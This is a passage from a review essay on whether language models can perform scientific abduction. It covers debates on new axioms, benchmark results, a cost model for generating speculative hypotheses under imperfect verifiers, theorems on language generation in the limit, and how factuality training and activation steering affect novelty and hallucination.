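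In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models are structurally incapable of the abduction that produces new scientific axioms. The title refers to Einstein's description of discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have found general relativity by looking for patterns in data, because Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. Deduction could not have supplied the axioms either, because it starts from them.

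According to Zahavy, Einstein imagined the physical sensations of an observer in free fall or in an accelerating elevator, and realised that acceleration would feel exactly like gravity. A language model has words for these sensations but no access to them. Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. To supply the missing step, Zahavy proposes world models, which are simulated environments where an AI system can act and observe the results. The proposal covers only the physical sciences.

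Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, doubt that a body is necessary. Their counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a constant. They say Planck was responding to a mathematical failure of classical physics, which predicted that a hot body would radiate infinite energy. Historians generally put more weight on his efforts to derive a formula that fitted new measurements, but bodily sensation plays no part in either version. Balani and Panda also cite Zheng-Xin, who points out in a reply to Zahavy that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction. This example is weaker, because Feynman already knew the equations he was trying to reach.

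Balani and Panda still deny that current models perform abduction, but for a different reason. They argue that a system will abandon a rule only if being wrong has physical consequences for it, and that a model with fixed weights faces none. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems became harder, while the entropy of its outputs, a measure of uncertainty, hardly changed. These results are evidence of poor calibration, but they don't show that only physical consequences could correct it. A research pipeline can drop a hypothesis after a failed experiment whether or not the failure affects the model.

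In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) accepts that bodily experience can lead to a hypothesis but denies that every hypothesis requires it. Farmer focuses on "identity abduction", the proposal that two apparently different structures are the same. In July 2026, Farmer showed the language model Claude Fable 5 a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion that a gravitational wave leaves, and asked it to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ideas. The model found that the figure used the same drawing convention as maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in between. It then proposed that the core mathematics of the two theories was equivalent.

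The proposal was specific enough to check. Both theories break a map of a sphere into patterns numbered by *ℓ*, from coarse to fine. Farmer reports that both operators multiply each pattern by a number proportional to (*ℓ* − 1)*ℓ*(*ℓ* + 1)(*ℓ* + 2), which removes the patterns with *ℓ* = 0 and *ℓ* = 1. Farmer made the first checks in the same workflow that produced the idea, and nobody has independently reproduced them. A person also supplied the search strategy, and the equivalence may not be new.

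If the case holds up, it refutes the claim that abduction always needs a body. But it has little bearing on the blocked channel, because Farmer does not expect the method to produce mechanisms or causal hypotheses. Farmer's proposed system does include the middle stage that channelling needs, because it ranks its candidates before trying to refute them. It ranks them by how deeply the two structures match, whether a computable check exists, and how valuable the result would be if true. The last two criteria are close to Peirce's refutability and fruitfulness. Farmer has designed a thirty-item benchmark for such systems but has not yet reported results.

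### What tests of models show

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, measured one part of the jump, which is giving up a default answer when the constraints rule it out. In their smallest puzzle, a hidden set lies between two known sets that have one element each. Without further constraints, the default is to give the hidden set one element too. The full puzzle adds an operation on the hidden set. The operation must move something, undo itself when repeated, and leave in place the element reached from the first known set. With at most three elements allowed in the hidden set, the only solution is one element that stays put and two that trade places. A random guess at the completed tables would be right 12% of the time.

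Fourteen models gave 13,300 answers to puzzles of this kind, and only one answer was the excluded default. Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the default in 106 of 108 trials when nothing ruled it out, and solved 159 of 162 trials when the constraints ruled it out. Two older models that answer without reasoning first, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, also avoided the default but nearly always broke one of the rules.

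The best models solved almost all of the puzzles even though the vocabulary was invented, which counts against the idea that models can only repeat the most familiar answer. These results do not settle Zahavy's claim, because Shi and colleagues supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy.

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than sixty papers on abduction in language models and divides the task into generating hypotheses and selecting the best one. It also reports tests of eleven models. On a set of medical cases, the newest model, GPT-5.4, did much better at selecting than at generating. When it ranked possible diagnoses, the right one was among its top three 98.7% of the time. When it generated the diagnoses itself, the figure was 63.0%, though this was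 graded differently. On everyday situations with surprising outcomes, a model acting as judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to enhanced human-written ones 61.5% of the time, up from 33.0% for the older GPT-4o. Selection was harder in long stories with scattered clues. The best model solved 68.0% of a set of murder mysteries, against a human average of 92.1%.

These figures suggest that a model can help compare hypotheses as well as propose them. But Salimi and colleagues base their two stages on Lipton, so selection in their survey means finding the best explanation. A benchmark of medical cases with known diagnoses does not measure whether a model can tell which uncertain mechanism a laboratory should test first. A model could be good at finding the most likely diagnosis and still rank experiments badly, for instance by ignoring their cost.

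### Treating hallucinations as unlikely hypotheses

*Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction* (Galitsky, 2026) proposes applying abduction to confabulated output by treating a hallucination as a hypothesis with a low prior probability and passing it to a logical solver. Given background knowledge, candidate features, a goal and constraints, the solver looks for a combination of features that would achieve the goal without breaking a constraint, and prefers simple combinations. If the result is also not part of a known standard design, Galitsky counts it as an invention.

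In the main example, an engineer asks whether a chemical reactor packed with catalyst could regulate its own temperature without external control. The model generates an answer in which hot spots could migrate along the catalyst through an "internal oscillatory catalytic feedback mechanism". This mechanism has no basis in reaction engineering. Galitsky lists it as a candidate, along with a graded catalyst, heat-conducting inserts, a staged feed and active cooling. The solver rejects the invented mechanism because no accepted theory supports it, and returns a design that combines the graded catalyst with the inserts.

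The solver would derive the same design without the invented mechanism, because the graded catalyst and the inserts were already on the list. Galitsky says that the hallucination inspired the design by widening the search. That may be true of the engineer, but showing it would require comparing engineers who saw the invented mechanism with engineers who did not.

The constraint that eliminates the mechanism is also a problem for channelling, because it amounts to strict suppression at a later stage and would delete the blocked channel as well. Peirce also valued consistency with well-confirmed beliefs, but as one of several considerations in deciding how soon to test a hypothesis. An idea can lack support without contradicting anything scientists have established.

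Galitsky tested the approach on Hall2Invent, a set of 30 questions designed to draw plausible but incorrect explanations from language models. The test compared a model alone, a model with constraint checking, a model with the abductive solver, and a full system that also generated rival explanations (counter-abduction). Detection in the table is an F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinated claims that a system flagged with the share of flagged claims that were hallucinated. Repair is the share of hallucinated answers for which the system found a hypothesis that satisfied every constraint. Yield is the share that led to a feasible and non-trivial invention.

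| System | Detection (F1) | Repair | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.38 | not reported | 0.06 |
| With constraint checking | 0.62 | 31% | 0.16 |
| With abductive solver | 0.73 | 46% | 0.30 |
| Full system | 0.78 | 67% | 0.39 |

Evaluators also rated the inventions from 1 to 5. The full system scored 4.0 for novelty and 4.2 for feasibility, compared with 3.4 and 3.8 for the solver without counter-abduction. The full system's yield was about 2.4 times that of constraint checking (0.39 compared with 0.16), although Galitsky writes that it nearly quadruples. If every question produced one hallucinated answer, the difference in yield would be about seven inventions.

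The results suggest that searching for alternatives produces more usable designs than deleting claims that fail a check. They don't show that the hallucinations led to those designs, because every system compared started from answers that contained hallucinations. To find out, Galitsky could run the full system on the same 30 questions with the hallucinated claims removed and count how many of the designs remain.

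## When more false candidates are worth having

A generator that guesses more freely tends to produce more true hypotheses and many more false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the verifier separates true hypotheses from false ones, how much damage a mistake does and how much each test costs.

### A model of what a candidate is worth

Let *p* be the share of a generator's candidates that are true, and *f* the false pass rate. The detection rate *s* is the share of true candidates that pass (the *t* of the earlier formula). A true candidate that passes is worth *V*. A false one that passes causes a loss *L*, such as a year of follow-up work on a channel that has nothing to do with the disease. Each test costs *c*. On average, a candidate is then worth

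*psV* − (1 − *p*)*fL* − *c*.

Bayes' theorem gives the share of passes that are true, as before.

Suppose a cautious generator proposes 100 candidates, of which 10% are true, and a bold one proposes 1,000, of which 2% are true. Each test detects 80% of true candidates. A true candidate that passes adds 100 in value, and a false one that passes subtracts 20. The table shows the total net value under three kinds of test and the share of true candidates at which testing breaks even.

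| Test | Cautious generator | Bold generator | Break-even share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false passes, cost 0.1 | 790 | 1,500 | 0.13% |
| 5% false passes, cost 0.1 | 700 | 520 | 1.36% |
| No false passes, cost 1 | 700 | 600 | 1.25% |

With a perfect and cheap test, the bold generator is better because it yields 16 true passes instead of eight, and testing its false candidates costs almost nothing. At a false pass rate of 5%, the cautious generator is better. The bold generator then produces 49 false passes and 16 true ones, so only about 25% of its passes are true, compared with 64% for the cautious generator. The two are equally good at a false pass rate of about 4%. A more expensive test also makes the cautious generator better, even if the test never passes a false candidate, because the bold generator needs ten times as many tests.

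The last column explains both reversals. Rearranging the formula shows that a candidate is worth testing only if its chance of being true exceeds (*fL* + *c*) / (*sV* + *fL*). The bold generator produces 900 more candidates than the cautious one but only ten more true ones, so 1.1% of the extra candidates are true. That is well above the 0.13% needed with the perfect, cheap test, but below what the other two tests require. The bold generator still makes a profit with all three tests, but its extra candidates lose money with those two.

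A larger loss from each false pass makes the difference much greater. If a false pass lost as much as a true one gained, the bold generator would lose 3,400 at a 5% false pass rate, while the cautious one would still gain 340. In his economy of research, Peirce used the cost of testing to decide which hypotheses to test first. Here, that cost also helps decide how many are worth generating.

### How often real verifiers pass false candidates

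Programming offers the best measurements, because researchers can check a program against a short set of tests and then a much longer one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let language models attempt each problem in a standard set up to 200 times, stopping at the first program that passed the short tests. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that passed the short tests lost between zero and eight points, depending on the setting.

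Even when computing cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten once wrong programs carried a penalty. For some weak models it was zero when that penalty exceeded the reward for a correct program. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests, so later attempts resemble the bold generator's extra 900 candidates. Newer models would give different numbers, but the reason for stopping early would remain wherever the tests are imperfect.

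Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general result for a system that submits one answer chosen at random from those that pass. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of submitting a correct answer approaches the share of passes that are true, and never exceeds it. For the bold generator with a 5% false pass rate, that ceiling is 25%. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but doesn't make a pass more trustworthy. A laboratory that can follow up many passes will still find more true hypotheses by testing more candidates, along with three false ones for each true one.

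Imperfect verifiers do much less harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that an imperfect verifier falls short of one with no false passes by at most the number of attempts times the false pass rate. With ten attempts and a false pass rate of 0.1%, the shortfall is therefore at most one percentage point.

Measured false pass rates are often far higher than that. In the programming data that Iyengar analysed, the short tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Language models acting as judges accepted 51% of wrong answers to a set of competition maths problems. At a false pass rate of 31%, the bold generator in the example would lose about 4,600, and the cautious one would gain about 230.

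In the programming figures, a test's false pass rate also depends on which model wrote the programs. Across 17 models, the more capable ones had a larger share of their wrong programs pass, presumably because their mistakes were subtler. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. The findings are compatible because weaker models write many more wrong programs to begin with. Iyengar concludes that developers should measure a verifier again whenever they change the generator. A reviewer who would catch a crude confabulation may likewise miss a false mechanism that sounds plausible.

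Bold generation is most promising where a proof checker can reject every invalid proof. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places software tests between a proof checker and no automatic check, and notes that they can both pass wrong programs and reject right ones. In the same study, models generated 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and for many problems the correct answers were rare, so choosing the most common answer misses them. On one set, Iyengar reports, that method levelled off at about 43% of problems for a small model, although the model had produced at least one correct answer for 98%. A reliable verifier could recover most of the difference.

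### What the model leaves out

The formula treats all true candidates as equally valuable, which favours the cautious generator. Suppose specialists would have tested three quarters of that generator's true hypotheses anyway, so proposing them adds no value. At a 5% false pass rate, its total would fall from 700 to 100, while the bold generator's would stay at 520 if all its true hypotheses were new. Comparing the generators therefore requires a measure of novelty as well as their hit rates.

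The example also favours boldness by assuming that the bold generator's 20 true candidates are all different, when a generator may produce the same ideas repeatedly. Iyengar describes a model that solved an average mathematics problem on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. They solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helped less than one might expect, because the two mostly failed on the same problems.

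The model also assumes that every candidate is tested. If the system can first rank candidates at little cost, a bold generator may be worth using even when tests are expensive. For example, if ranking the 1,000 candidates costs almost nothing and puts 15 of the 20 true ones in the top 200, testing only those 200, at a cost of 1 each and with no false passes, would earn 1,000. Testing all the candidates would earn 600, and the cautious generator would earn 700. So the case for generating freely depends a good deal on the ranking step.

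### Blind variation and selective retention

The idea of producing many unsupported variations and keeping the few that work is much older than AI. The psychologist Donald Campbell named it "blind variation and selective retention" in 1960, drawing on nineteenth-century writers such as Alexander Bain and Ernst Mach. Simonton (2022) stresses in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell never required the variations to be random. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", which fits language models better. A language model's proposals are far from random, but the blocked channel in the drug example is still unjustified when the model first proposes it.

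Campbell claimed that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements". *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, considers the objection that this is true by definition. If an idea goes beyond what anyone knows, nobody can know beforehand that it is right, so someone has to try it.

Simonton's own definition of creativity similarly implies that creative ideas always need testing, but it doesn't determine how many a laboratory should test. The definition multiplies three quantities between zero and one: how unlikely the person was to think of the idea at first, how useful the idea turns out to be, and how little the person knew about its usefulness in advance. An idea that had a 10% initial probability, proved 90% useful and was half expected to work scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.4. An idea that its creator already knew would work scores zero.

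Simonton once proposed an answer, the equal-odds rule, under which the share of a creator's attempts that succeed doesn't depend on how many the creator makes. If the rule held for the cautious generator, 10% of its candidates would still be true when it produced 1,000 instead of 100, and the total at a 5% false pass rate would be 7,000. But the rule was about people's finished works, and several studies have challenged it. Simonton now considers the rule a distortion of Campbell's theory, which was about trying out ideas in thought.

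Critics of Campbell's theory reply that creative people use knowledge to guide their guesses. In the cost model, this guidance raises *p*, and the calculation shows how valuable a higher *p* is when tests are expensive or unreliable. Selection is still necessary because even a specialist's proposals are mostly wrong when the problem is hard.

### Language generation in the limit

A branch of theoretical computer science studies the related question of whether a system that avoids errors must miss much of what is correct. This work began with a game called "language generation in the limit", which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024.

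In this game, a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary and a generator both know a list of possible languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, so that each eventually appears. After each reveal, the generator must output a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. An output outside the target counts as a hallucination, even if the generator had grounds for its guess.

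A generator is consistent if it makes only a finite number of errors, so every output after some point belongs to the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a consistent generator exists for every countable list, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most interesting lists, no method can always identify the target language. A generator doesn't need to identify the target, because it can stick to strings that belong to several of the possible languages. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their generator covered less and less of the target as it became more reliable.

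Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that this trade-off is often unavoidable. In their terms, a generator has breadth if it can eventually produce every unseen member of the target, and suffers from mode collapse if it can't. In trained models, researchers measure the corresponding problem as a loss of diversity. If no method can identify the target from the list, no generator in a large class can be consistent and also have breadth. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time, as language models do.

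The main idea of the proof is that a generator with both properties would eventually be able to produce exactly the unseen members of the target. An observer could then identify the target by checking which strings the generator can produce, but identifying the target is impossible by assumption.

Full breadth is a demanding standard, however, because a generator fails it by missing even a few strings. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings in a fixed order and asked what fraction of the target a generator covers as one looks further along the list. They found a consistent generator that always covers a positive fraction, and later improved this to one half. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half before the generator gets to it. So requiring consistency does not limit a generator to covering a negligible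 part of the target.

### What changes when outputs have deadlines

In Kleinberg and Wei's result, a string counts however late the generator outputs it. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines. The target's strings are now ordered by preference, for example with simpler ones first, and the *i*th string counts only if the generator outputs it by step *D*(*i*). The generator outputs some fraction of the first *i* strings on time, and the timely density is the lowest level to which this fraction keeps returning as *i* grows.

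Ganju and colleagues prove that for some lists of languages, every consistent generator has a timely density of zero, however generous the deadlines. In one of their examples, the strings are whole numbers, divided into blocks that double in size: 1, then 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on. One possible target contains every number. Another, language A, contains everything up to 7 and then only the first number of each block, so 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on. Language B contains everything up to 15 and then 16, 32, 64 and so on. The list continues like this, with each language containing the one before. Every language except the full set becomes very sparse. A, for example, includes only 14 of the first 1,023 numbers.

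The proof then goes as follows:

1. The adversary starts by revealing members of A. Since A might be the target, a consistent generator must eventually stop outputting other numbers, such as 9 or 21.
2. The adversary keeps to A until the deadlines for a very long initial run of numbers have passed. By then the generator has delivered only a tiny fraction of that run, namely some members of A and whatever others it risked earlier.
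3. The adversary reveals 9, which rules out A, and does the same with B, then with the next language, and so on.

The adversary eventually reveals every number, so the target was always the full set. The fraction delivered on time is closer to zero at the end of each stage, and the stages never end. Without deadlines, the generator could output the numbers it had avoided after seeing 9 and still get credit for them.

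The solution is to allow errors indefinitely, provided that their share of all outputs shrinks towards zero. The algorithm of Ganju and colleagues follows a consistent generator at most steps. At rare, randomly chosen steps, it picks a language from a slowly growing list of candidates and outputs its first unused string. It may therefore output 9 while A still looks like the target. The algorithm achieves a timely density of one half, again the highest possible, for any superlinear deadlines, meaning that *D*(*i*) grows faster than any fixed multiple of *i*.

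The deadlines must be superlinear because linear ones would require too many speculative outputs. If *D*(*i*) = *i*², only 1,000 strings come due in the first million steps, so a few thousand speculative outputs could cover them while making up less than 1% of the total. If *D*(*i*) = 10*i*, 100,000 strings come due in the same time. Covering any fixed fraction of them by speculation would take a fixed fraction of all steps, so the error rate could not shrink to zero. Ganju and colleagues prove that the timely density is again zero in the worst case for linear deadlines.

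Their impossibility result concerns a generator's performance at its worst moments. They also show that a consistent generator can keep returning to a timely density of one half, even if each string is due as early as possible, at *D*(*i*) = *i*. In the example, the generator's coverage repeatedly collapses but can recover in between.

### When the examples leave out most of the target

Research resembles a version of the game in which the adversary never reveals part of the target, just as the literature doesn't contain every truth. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, find that errors can be even more valuable in this version. If the adversary reveals only 10% of the target, a consistent generator can guarantee covering at most 5% of it, while a generator whose error rate shrinks to zero can guarantee 90%. This second generator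 can take any amount of time to produce a string, so even very rare speculation eventually reaches every string missing from the examples.

Errors don't always help. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study uncountable collections, whose members can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For some of these, no consistent generator exists, but there is a generator that makes errors forever at a rate that approaches zero. For at least one other collection, a consistent generator exists but covers a negligible fraction of the target, and no amount of hallucination lets any generator guarantee more.

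### From the game to the laboratory

The theorems of Ganju and Strauss and their colleagues support occasional speculation by an otherwise reliable generator, which is very different from the bold generator in the cost model, where 98% of candidates are false. The speculative outputs in the game are also systematic, because each one belongs to a language that might be the target. They are more like conjectures drawn from a rival theory than invented citations.

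Evidence from nature also isn't timed to mislead, as an adversary's would be. To prove their impossibility result, Ganju and colleagues needed only one list of languages on which every consistent generator fails, and an actual research problem may not have that nested structure. The results also concern infinite time, so a consistent generator could make a billion errors before its last one. No finite experiment could distinguish it from a generator that keeps making errors forever at a falling rate.

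A string can also belong to a language without being true, since the language could consist of grammatical sentences or working programs as easily as correct hypotheses. The adversary in the basic game gives only correct examples, while the scientific literature contains mistakes. The generator also never runs an experiment. In the drug example, nobody supplies a long series of true mechanisms from which to infer the next.

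The basic game has no verifier, which is the most important difference for channelling. A correct output adds to the generator's coverage even if nobody can distinguish it from the errors around it. A laboratory gains nothing from a true mechanism in a list of guesses until a test identifies it, so the false pass rate and the cost of testing matter again. The theorems give a reason to let a generator speculate, but they can't show that doing so is worthwhile for a laboratory.

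Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator can be both consistent and broad for every countable list if it also receives examples of strings outside the target. Failed experiments provide similar feedback, but they can reject a true hypothesis, whereas the theorem assumes that the negative examples are always right.

In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) add a perfect verifier to the game, with mathematics in mind. A proof checker can verify that a statement is valid, but not that it is worth having. One example is a machine-checked equation that combines π, *e*, the golden ratio and two famous functions but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2. With the checker, a generator can cover every valuable statement without ever outputting a false one, which is impossible in general without it. But the checker doesn't help the generator find the valuable statements, so it outputs endless trivial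 ones instead of errors.

They also calculate how much allowing trivial statements increases coverage, using a pair of languages constructed for the purpose. If the literature records 10% of the valuable statements, a generator that may output only finitely many trivial ones can be guaranteed to cover 5% of the valuable ones. If it may output infinitely many trivial statements, even as a vanishing share of its output, the guarantee rises to 95%. In the cost model, a trivial truth is a true pass with a *V* near zero, so even a laboratory with a perfect verifier needs another way to decide which true results are worth pursuing.

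## Whether factuality methods make a model's ideas less novel

In the cost model, each generator's boldness was fixed, but developers can change it. Many use factuality methods to make a model's statements more accurate. In the drug example, such a method might remove the idea of a blocked channel along with the invented citation.

An idea's novelty is how much it differs from what people already know, while a system's diversity is how much its outputs differ from one another. A system can have either without the other. For example, a model that listed fifty mechanisms from a textbook would produce diverse ideas but no novel ones. Researchers often measure diversity because they can do so without searching the literature.

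The evidence so far suggests that the effect on novelty depends on the method. Nobody seems to have published the most relevant experiment, which would be to train a model for factual accuracy and then measure how novel its scientific hypotheses are.

### Training a model to be accurate

The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) classifies factuality methods by whether they act on the training data, the training itself or the model's output. Preference training and rewards for abstaining both act on the training itself.

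In preference training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring procedure decides which answer in each pair is more accurate. The model then learns to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. A common algorithm, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ(*β*[log(π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂))]).

Here *y*₁ is the better answer and *y*₂ the worse one. π(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives the answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the same probability before this training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour.

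*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) scored answers automatically, without human labels, either by comparing their claims with retrieved text or by using the model's own confidence. On topics outside the training set, a larger share of Llama-2's claims were correct after training on these scores than with general preference training or accuracy-oriented decoding. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies the same training algorithm to summaries.

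Both kinds of score would penalize the blocked-channel mechanism, because no document supports it and a well-calibrated model should have little confidence in it. Unless the developer exempts openly tentative statements, training penalizes an untested mechanism much as it penalizes an invented citation. We therefore have good reason to expect some loss of novelty, though we can't infer from this how large it would be.

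Kalai and colleagues argue that models should not benefit from guessing, and rewards for abstaining apply that idea to training. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, that threshold is one half.

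Under that rule, a model would lose 0.96 points on average for stating a mechanism with a 2% chance of being true, like the bold generator's average candidate. A model rewarded this way for everything it wrote would learn to withhold such mechanisms, even when cheap, reliable tests made them worth testing. The conflict disappears if the reward covers only claims of fact. "Nobody knows, but the drug may block this channel" is accurate, and a developer could grade it that way.

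### Correcting a model as it writes

Other factuality methods don't change the trained model. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft. For the drug, it might write a question about what the 2019 paper measured, fail to answer it consistently and drop the citation.

Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how a language model picks each word. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and a programmer can read a prediction for the next word from an early layer as well as the last. DoLa favours words whose probability grows between the two. Suppose the model is naming the capital of Australia, and an early layer gives "Sydney" a 40% probability and "Canberra" 10%, while the last layer gives them 45% and 40%. Ordinary decoding favours Sydney. But Canberra's probability has quadrupled and Sydney's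 has barely changed, so DoLa gives Canberra a 78% chance if those are the only two candidates. DoLa excludes words that are very unlikely in the last layer, because otherwise it could favour a word whose probability rose from almost nothing to slightly more.

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt, so the model can draw on them instead of relying on memory.

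In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They expected each method to reduce creativity. Following psychologists, they distinguished convergent creativity, which means solving a problem correctly within its constraints, from divergent creativity, which means producing different ideas.

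One test used 199 competitive programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions. The model had to solve each problem while avoiding up to five forbidden techniques. Its divergent score was the share of techniques in its program that appeared in none of the human solutions. In the other test, three of the models revised stories to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. The divergent score there measured how rarely a story repeated sequences of two to four words. The table shows the change in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method.

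| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5%, mostly gains | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

Convergent creativity hardly changed, and most of the changes in divergent creativity were small. For example, if 20% of a model's techniques were new to begin with, a 3% relative gain would raise that to 20.6%.

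The measures also have weaknesses. The divergent score for programming doesn't depend on whether the program works, so a broken program that uses an unusual technique scores well. The 12.5% gain came from the smallest model, the one most likely to write broken programs. The score for stories counts sequences of words, which can change while the plot stays the same. The methods are meant to make models more accurate, but Banerjee and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their results can't show how much creativity models lose for a given gain in accuracy.

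They suggest that Chain of Verification helps because asking questions makes the model explore alternatives. But the method also lets the model write its answer again, and they did not test whether that alone would have the same effect. None of the three methods involves training, so the results don't show what preference training or rewards for abstaining would do.

### Retrieval as a source of ideas

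Banerjee and colleagues attribute the weak effect of retrieval to irrelevant documents. The programming problems are written as short narratives, while the collection held tutorials, documentation and existing code. The retrieved passages often lacked the insight needed to solve the problem.

Better-chosen documents can increase novelty. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system that searches the literature and then proposes research ideas. When the system searched other fields instead of only its own, its ideas' novelty scores rose by 5.3% against the whole literature and by 30.7% against papers in the same field. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that removing a graph of scientific knowledge from a system for research on AI models made the system's hypotheses less diverse.

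However, giving every attempt the same information may have the opposite effect. In the formal model of *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), more information about a task makes independent proposals more alike, because they all depend on the same signal. If fifty attempts at the drug question all start from the same three reviews, many will probably propose the mechanisms those reviews emphasise.

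These systems use retrieval to supply material for new ideas, and they let the model go beyond the retrieved documents. Using retrieval to strictly suppress confabulation would prevent this, no matter how good the search was.

### Whether creativity and error share mechanisms inside a model

DoLa reduced divergent creativity in most of the tests. To find out why, Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a layer's activity whether the model was about to write a divergent program. Activity in early layers predicted this better than activity in later ones, and DoLa subtracts the predictions of an early layer. When the researchers instead amplified the five layers most associated with creativity and suppressed the five least associated with it, divergent scores rose in LLaMA and Qwen models without reducing convergent creativity. They had to train separate classifiers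 for each model.

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) found that creativity and hallucination tend to rise and fall together across decoding settings. This correlation doesn't show that the two have a common cause inside the model. To test for one, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, who cite the result in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026), changed the model's internal activity and observed the effects on both.

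They first disabled small components of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, replacing each component's output with its average output to remove its response to the particular text. They ranked the components by how much disabling them reduced creativity on two story-writing tasks and kept the top ten for each model. They then disabled each of these while the model answered 2,000 questions from each of two factual question sets.

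Disabling several of the ten components raised accuracy far more than disabling one of 200 randomly chosen components typically did. With one of the ten disabled, for example, Llama correctly named the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo. But Glazer and colleagues present results only for the components that clearly beat the random ones, so disabling a component that supports creativity may not always raise accuracy.

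In a second experiment, the researchers asked each model for two stories about the same three words, one unconventional and one ordinary. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity across 50 such pairs to get a "creativity direction". They could then steer the model by adding this direction to its internal activity as it wrote, or subtracting it.

Steering towards creativity made the models less accurate, and steering away from it made them more accurate. One model answered 50.2% of trivia questions correctly without steering, 44.0% with the strongest push towards creativity and 54.2% with the strongest push away from it. The other model's figures were 45.0%, 33.8% and 50.0%. The gains in creativity were modest. The strongest push towards creativity raised the measure of how surprisingly a story develops by about 12% in the first model and 5% in the second. The strongest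 push away lowered it by about a quarter in both.

Glazer and colleagues also computed a "hallucination direction" from the difference between wrong and right answers to trivia questions. They compared it with the creativity direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. As a control, they used the direction from negative to positive film reviews. Its similarity to the other two directions was near zero in Llama (−0.07 and −0.13) but not in Qwen (−0.46 and −0.39). Directions in Qwen can therefore be substantially related even when their subjects are not, which makes the 0.74 somewhat less striking.

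Another possible explanation for the overlap is that the common direction might partly represent unfamiliarity, which would accompany both creativity and error without being the mechanism behind either. The right and wrong answers came from different questions, and models tend to get obscure questions wrong. The unconventional stories also took the models away from familiar material.

The results are still good evidence that creativity and accuracy can depend on the same mechanisms, because changing one thing inside the model affected both. But the experiments covered only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and measured creativity mainly through stories and accuracy through short factual answers. Steering towards creativity also raised scores on three of four tests of divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for everyday objects. Glazer and colleagues leave open whether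 the same trade-off affects scientific ideas.

The effect on novelty may well take a different form for scientific hypotheses. A useful hypothesis, unlike a story, has to fit known facts. The blocked channel, for example, is worth proposing only if the brain's immune cells have that channel. If steering made a model 11 percentage points less accurate, the model might propose stranger mechanisms, but it would also make more mistakes about the underlying biology.

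### What general post-training does to diversity

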